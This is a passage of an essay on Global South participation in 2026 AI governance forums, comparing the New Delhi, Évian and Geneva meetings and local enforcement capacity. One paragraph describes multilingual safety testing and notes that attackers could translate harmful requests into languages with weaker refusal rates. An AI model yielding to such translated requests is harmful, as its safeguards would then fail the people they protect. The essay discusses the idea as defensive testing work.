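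Some of the evidence Wiaterek and colleagues give is shaky. They put the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10 percent of GDP, or $4.12 billion. Those figures can't both be right, since Africa's GDP was more than $2.5 trillion, and $4.12 billion is under 0.2 percent of that. Their M-PESA example shows that a secure service can win customers, but not that testing whether a model can help with pathogens would benefit a Kenyan start-up. Their nuclear example, a plant in the Philippines that cost over $2 billion and never operated, illustrates the danger of ignoring local conditions, which is close to Diya's complaint. They also define safety broadly enough to include bias and disruption to jobs, so they are defending a wider agenda than Bletchley's.

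### Competition and shared tools

Summits have limited time, so discussing pathogens leaves less time for elections. At a webinar held by Brookings (2025), the researcher Chinasa Okolo said that the usual accounts of AI safety often favour Western perspectives and technical risk and neglect wider harms to society. Yet Brookings later observed that the official summits had narrowed and that the ethics and safety communities were both meeting at side events. If both communities have lost their place on the main programme, neither can have gained much at the other's expense.

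Small governments probably face the hardest choices about which AI risks to work on. A ministry with three AI specialists cannot have them check a welfare system and study biological weapons in the same month, so it matters a good deal whether the two jobs can share tools.

Multilingual safety testing is a promising case. At the February 2026 launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission pointed out that developers test most models mainly in English, although India alone has 22 official languages (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). AI companies had just promised at the New Delhi summit to work on multilingual performance benchmarks.

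Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some local languages, the phrase for "waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. To test for this, a team would have native speakers write the question as a patient would ask it, put it to the model, and have a midwife who knows the language judge the answer.

The same team could test for misuse by writing requests for help with a pathogen, or for a fake statement by a politician, in both English and Bangla, and counting how often the model refused. Suppose it refused 198 of 200 requests in English and only 160 in Bangla. That would be a problem for California as well as Dhaka, because an attacker anywhere, unlike a patient who needs the model to work in her own language, could translate the request into whichever language had the weakest safeguards and translate the answer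 back.

Native speakers, access to the models and a way to report failures would serve both purposes, but a pathogen test also needs biologists, and its results may have to stay secret, while a childbirth test is more useful if its results are public. A promise to improve performance doesn't guarantee safety, because a model that writes better Bangla can also write better Bangla propaganda. Tests of language models also won't catch misinformation such as an old video with a false caption.

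Organisations on both sides have begun to combine the agendas. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit known for its warnings about extreme risks, recommended before the New Delhi summit that countries be able to audit the AI used within their borders. It also wanted the Global South to take part in testing for extreme-risk capabilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposes a review of local harms and benefits, led by the Global Majority and modelled on Bengio's scientific report.

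Companies may still ignore what the testers find. At the launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology firm Cognizant said companies face no penalty for being unsafe. The work is also enormous, since Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and the Masakhane African Language Hub is working on 50. Someone will have to decide which language comes next and whether to begin with childbirth or pathogens.

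## Whether wider participation changes what forums decide

Even if Bangladesh had a seat at every forum, the decisions might stay the same. Policymakers in rich countries often prefer to meet in small groups, for better reasons than convenience. Three meetings in 2026 provide a rough test of those reasons: an open summit in New Delhi, a G7 meeting at Évian in France, and the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva.

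### The case for small forums

Very few countries have a frontier AI industry to regulate. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). If those two governments agreed on how companies must test a dangerous model before releasing it, the other 191 UN members would get most of the benefit without signing an agreement themselves.

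Small groups also agree faster and can agree to more. When governments write a text by consensus, each additional government can remove a sentence but can't force one in. Something like this seems to have happened at Bletchley, where 28 countries backed the declaration but only ten signed a more specific statement on safety testing, as Research ICT Africa notes. Only ten countries and the EU supported the 2024 Seoul declaration, which called for more safety institutes and a network to link them.

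Rules made by a small group of countries can later be adopted by others. In a 2023 post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Adan gives two precedents. The EU's data protection law influenced legislation around the world, and more than 130 countries joined a plan for a global minimum tax that began in the OECD and the G20.

The point about who builds AI is the strongest of these, but it mainly supports talks between the United States and China. It does little to justify the G7, which includes Italy but not China.

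### Adan's replies

Adan wrote her post to argue for including the Global South, and she gives five replies. Two of them hold only if the rules need worldwide compliance.

As AI development gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, many more countries will eventually have capabilities that only a few have today. For some risks, a single lax government is enough to undo everyone else's work. Adan's example is software for designing biological molecules, which needs relatively little computing power. If one country fails to stop someone publishing a tool that helps with weapons, people anywhere can download it.

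The other is that countries that help write rules are more likely to follow them. Adan cites two failed treaties, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which rich countries led and excluded countries came to distrust. These precedents are weaker than they look, because opponents within rich countries did much to defeat both treaties. France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting treaty in 2012.

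Both replies are much weaker if a rule only has to bind the companies that build the largest models. Nepal's compliance would not make a rule about testing a model in California before release any more effective, though it could matter a great deal for a rule about publishing biological software.

Adan's other two replies hold even if only AI's developers have to comply. The first is that people in the Global South know things about AI that its developers don't, for instance from labelling data or from dealing with problems that are rare in rich countries. The second is that it is unfair to leave most of the world out of decisions that affect it. The fairness reply is the hardest to refute because it makes no prediction, but for the same reason it can't show that wider participation would change the decisions.

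Diya also replies that excluded countries may join a rival group, and she pointed to China's efforts to win over developing countries. In July 2026, less than two weeks after the UN met in Geneva, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on supply chains for chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June. The UN's open invitation evidently did not prevent either group from forming. Rich countries might have prevented this by including developing countries earlier, but that can't be tested now.

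### New Delhi, February 2026

The Indian government reported about 600,000 in-person attendees and more than 900,000 online views for its AI Impact Summit (Digital India, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The British trade body techUK, which had 21 member companies there, put attendance at over 300,000 (techUK, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Neither explains how it counted. The government may have counted people again on each day they came, but this is a guess. Many visitors were students and members of the public who had come to see an exhibition, so even the lower figure is a poor guide to who influenced the outcome. The government's count of delegations, which came from over 100 countries, is more useful.

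India did change the subject. It set up seven working groups, on matters such as skills, inclusion and access to computing power, and concentrated on getting AI into use in farming, health care and schools. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted how often each summit's declaration referred to "AI safety":

| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Countries endorsing |
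|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 90 |

(Counts for Paris vary by a few countries. The New Delhi figure is from the Indian government's final list.)

The declining use of the word "safety" in summit texts does not necessarily mean that a wider group cares less about safety. The largest drop came in Paris, under a G7 host, and the best-known refusals to sign there came from Britain and the United States. Britain complained that the Paris text did too little about national security, while the American vice president used his speech to attack European regulation. Both countries signed in New Delhi. The US government had lost interest in the word by then, so the Global South was not solely responsible for its disappearance.

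The declaration commits its endorsers to very little. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the endorsers "take note" of seven initiatives and documents, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without committing to it. One of the seven is a charter on spreading access to AI. The declaration has 92 endorsers, but only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter, although it is also voluntary. A defender of small forums would expect roughly this result.

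The final endorsers are 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, slightly more than the 88 reported when the summit closed. They include Bangladesh and Nepal, which did not sign at Bletchley, and 12 African countries, up from three at Bletchley. Nigeria signed at Bletchley but is not on the final list, and South Africa and Pakistan are also missing.

The companies' promises are better evidence that a different host can get a different result. Thirteen AI developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages and cultures. At Seoul, 16 companies had made promises about frontier safety. India has many languages, so it had reason to ask for different promises.

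These promises are also voluntary. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), the usage data are due by the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, and companies will probably report their progress through channels such as the G7's Hiroshima framework. India may therefore have to rely on the rich countries' system to find out whether companies kept the promise it won.

Some people thought the India AI Impact Summit had neglected too much to reach its declaration. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that delegates discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) reports his complaint and points out that the declaration calls for equitable AI without addressing the concentration of computing power and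 expertise in a few countries.

Civil society groups had more room to take part than before, but not much more influence. India accredited their events and included some in the main programme. One side meeting brought together more than 400 people, but its organisers wrote in Tech Policy Press that little connected such discussions to the talks where governments settled the outcome. They call this a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups are invited to speak but have almost no part in setting the agenda or making decisions. (One of the four writers, Shashank Mohan, is a fellow at Diya's institute, but the article is not the institute's.) Civil society groups could not attend at all on the day that Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives.

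Brookings adds that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that the only all-women panel was held in a distant room during the last session of the last day. The critics want a larger role for people like themselves, so it is reasonable to discount their accounts somewhat, but it is hard to attribute their complaint about a locked door on the main day to bias.

India did not rely on the wide forum alone, either. On 20 February, while its guests were still in town, it joined Pax Silica.

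### Évian, June 2026

The G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June. France invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the French company Mistral, and the leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure with technology executives over a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. France also brought five partner countries into the discussions, and four of them (India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt) are in the Global South. The summit was therefore more open than the G7's membership suggests, but technology companies had access to the leaders that Bangladesh and Nigeria did not.

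If small groups can agree to more, the G7's seven rich governments, whose leaders met the main American AI developers over lunch, should have gone well beyond what was agreed in New Delhi. The leaders were more specific on children's safety, calling for AI systems suited to the user's age and joint action against AI-made images of child abuse. Their other AI discussions were mostly about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information on incidents. G7 ministers had updated the Hiroshima reporting framework in May, but the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

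A small group can act quickly only if its members want to act together. The United States, a G7 member, has most of the world's AI computing power, and its government prefers to act alone. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. His administration had also delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. At a discussion that Brookings helped to organise in July, participants said many Pax Silica members, including some in the G7, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

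### Geneva, July 2026

All 193 UN members were invited to the meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues write that all of them attended, but this is probably wrong, since one delegate estimated that about 100 countries were there. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. This is a real change from Bletchley, although "Asia" includes Japan and China as well as Nepal.

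The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, though Aneja and Gupta describe the country as absent or peripheral. Germany sent a federal minister.

The meeting decided almost nothing, in keeping with its mandate. Officials had said beforehand that the Dialogue would complement existing initiatives and exclude military AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The co-chairs were expected to produce a written summary. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child safety pledge and called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030, but these were his own proposals.

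UN agencies also launched an expanded online guide to the help they offer countries with AI. A UNESCO official told delegates that only 87 of the agencies' 623 capacity-building initiatives involved more than one agency, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A ministry in a small country may therefore have to deal with several UN offices that don't work together.

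In the consultations, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others, including companies and civil society, put safety first. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) fits the governments' view, describing AI as first and foremost a development issue for the Global South. The consultation results suggest that a meeting of governments and a meeting of campaigners would choose different agendas even if they came from the same countries, which complicates the dispute over which risks should come first.

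Sigdel, writing from Nepal, thought the Dialogue was useful and found broad agreement there on the need for a global framework. But the circumstances of developing countries got less attention than the opportunities of AI, and he heard little about the environment, Indigenous communities or people with disabilities. He writes that many people in Nepal think of AI as a tool for generating content and equate it with ChatGPT. Two days of discussion about how AI will transform every sector do not address conditions in a country like that.

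Sigdel's account is one person's impression of a large meeting, and others were more positive. Several participants in the July discussion with Brookings saw Geneva as the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Five civil society coalitions partly support Sigdel in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They found too few women and Indigenous people among the speakers and too little direct exchange with governments, and they asked the UN to help people from the Global South get visas to attend.

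Diya does not seem to have commented publicly on New Delhi, Évian or Geneva. Before the Geneva meeting, her institute sent the UN recommendations that included tracking whether governments keep the commitments they make there, but the governments made no commitments that could be tracked. The Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027, so long-term tracking would need a new decision by the General Assembly.

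In September Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI, as Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports. No forum, large or small, can get around that refusal. While it lasts, the choice between a larger and a smaller forum matters less for the control of frontier models than either side tends to assume. It matters more for languages, training and money, where India made some gains in New Delhi without asking the United States to accept a binding rule.

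### Laws without regulators

Some countries that want a say in global AI rules cannot yet enforce their own. Shoumya Chowdhury and Anmita Das, two former Bangladeshi civil servants now at the University of Melbourne, describe Bangladesh's case in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (2026). The country's new AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with court-like powers. Yet the government's main databases can't exchange data, and the planned data authority will probably start with about a dozen officials borrowed from the technology ministry, most of whom know nothing about machine learning.

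Other countries are in a similar position to Bangladesh. Ghana's strategy, launched in 2023, promised a Responsible AI Office that still does not exist. Indonesia has waited since 2020 for its AI Ethics Council. By 2023, Rwanda had raised $1.2 million, less than 2 percent of the estimated $76.5 million it needs over five years to carry out its policy.

Chowdhury and Das want developing countries to put four things in place first: government databases that work together, one properly funded regulator, training for civil servants before they use AI, and a focus on two or three sectors. They don't want these countries to wait before governing AI. Their evidence supports an objection to Diya's case, although they don't discuss seats at international forums. A government with a dozen suitable officials might do more for its citizens by keeping them at home than by sending them to Geneva.

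The objection also weakens some arguments on both sides of the debate about small forums. If rules spread because other countries copy them, those countries adopt the text long before anyone can apply it. Chowdhury and Das say that Bangladesh's policy reads like an EU document, and Diya made a similar complaint about the country's data protection bill. Adan's hope that early inclusion will secure compliance has the same weakness, because a government may sign a rule on biological software in good faith and have nobody to enforce it.

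But a lack of capacity is a poor reason to leave countries out. Only eight of the EU's 27 members had formally named their national enforcement bodies under the AI Act by the August 2025 deadline, and nobody suggests keeping the other 19 out of AI talks. Governments also asked for help building capacity during the consultations for Geneva, so at least some of them see a seat as a way to get it. In New Delhi, Guterres called for a $3 billion global AI fund, which, if fully funded, would pay for about 39 plans the size of Rwanda's.

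Capacity also affects what a country can do with its seat. Bąk and colleagues warn that governments without their own experts can't negotiate confidently with frontier AI companies and may end up leaving their lawmaking to foreign consultants or the companies themselves. Nigeria may be an example. Chowdhury and Das write that a Google report recommending cloud services, which Google sells, guided the country's 2025 AI strategy, and that the company committed $2.1 million to the strategy's development.

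Countries could pool their expertise. Sigdel wants developing countries to settle their priorities and agree on common positions before the New York meeting. Nepal would not need its own specialist in every subject if Bangladesh or Sri Lanka could share one. But the countries would have to agree on a joint brief by May, and some of the ministries involved have not yet managed to share data with other ministries in their own government.
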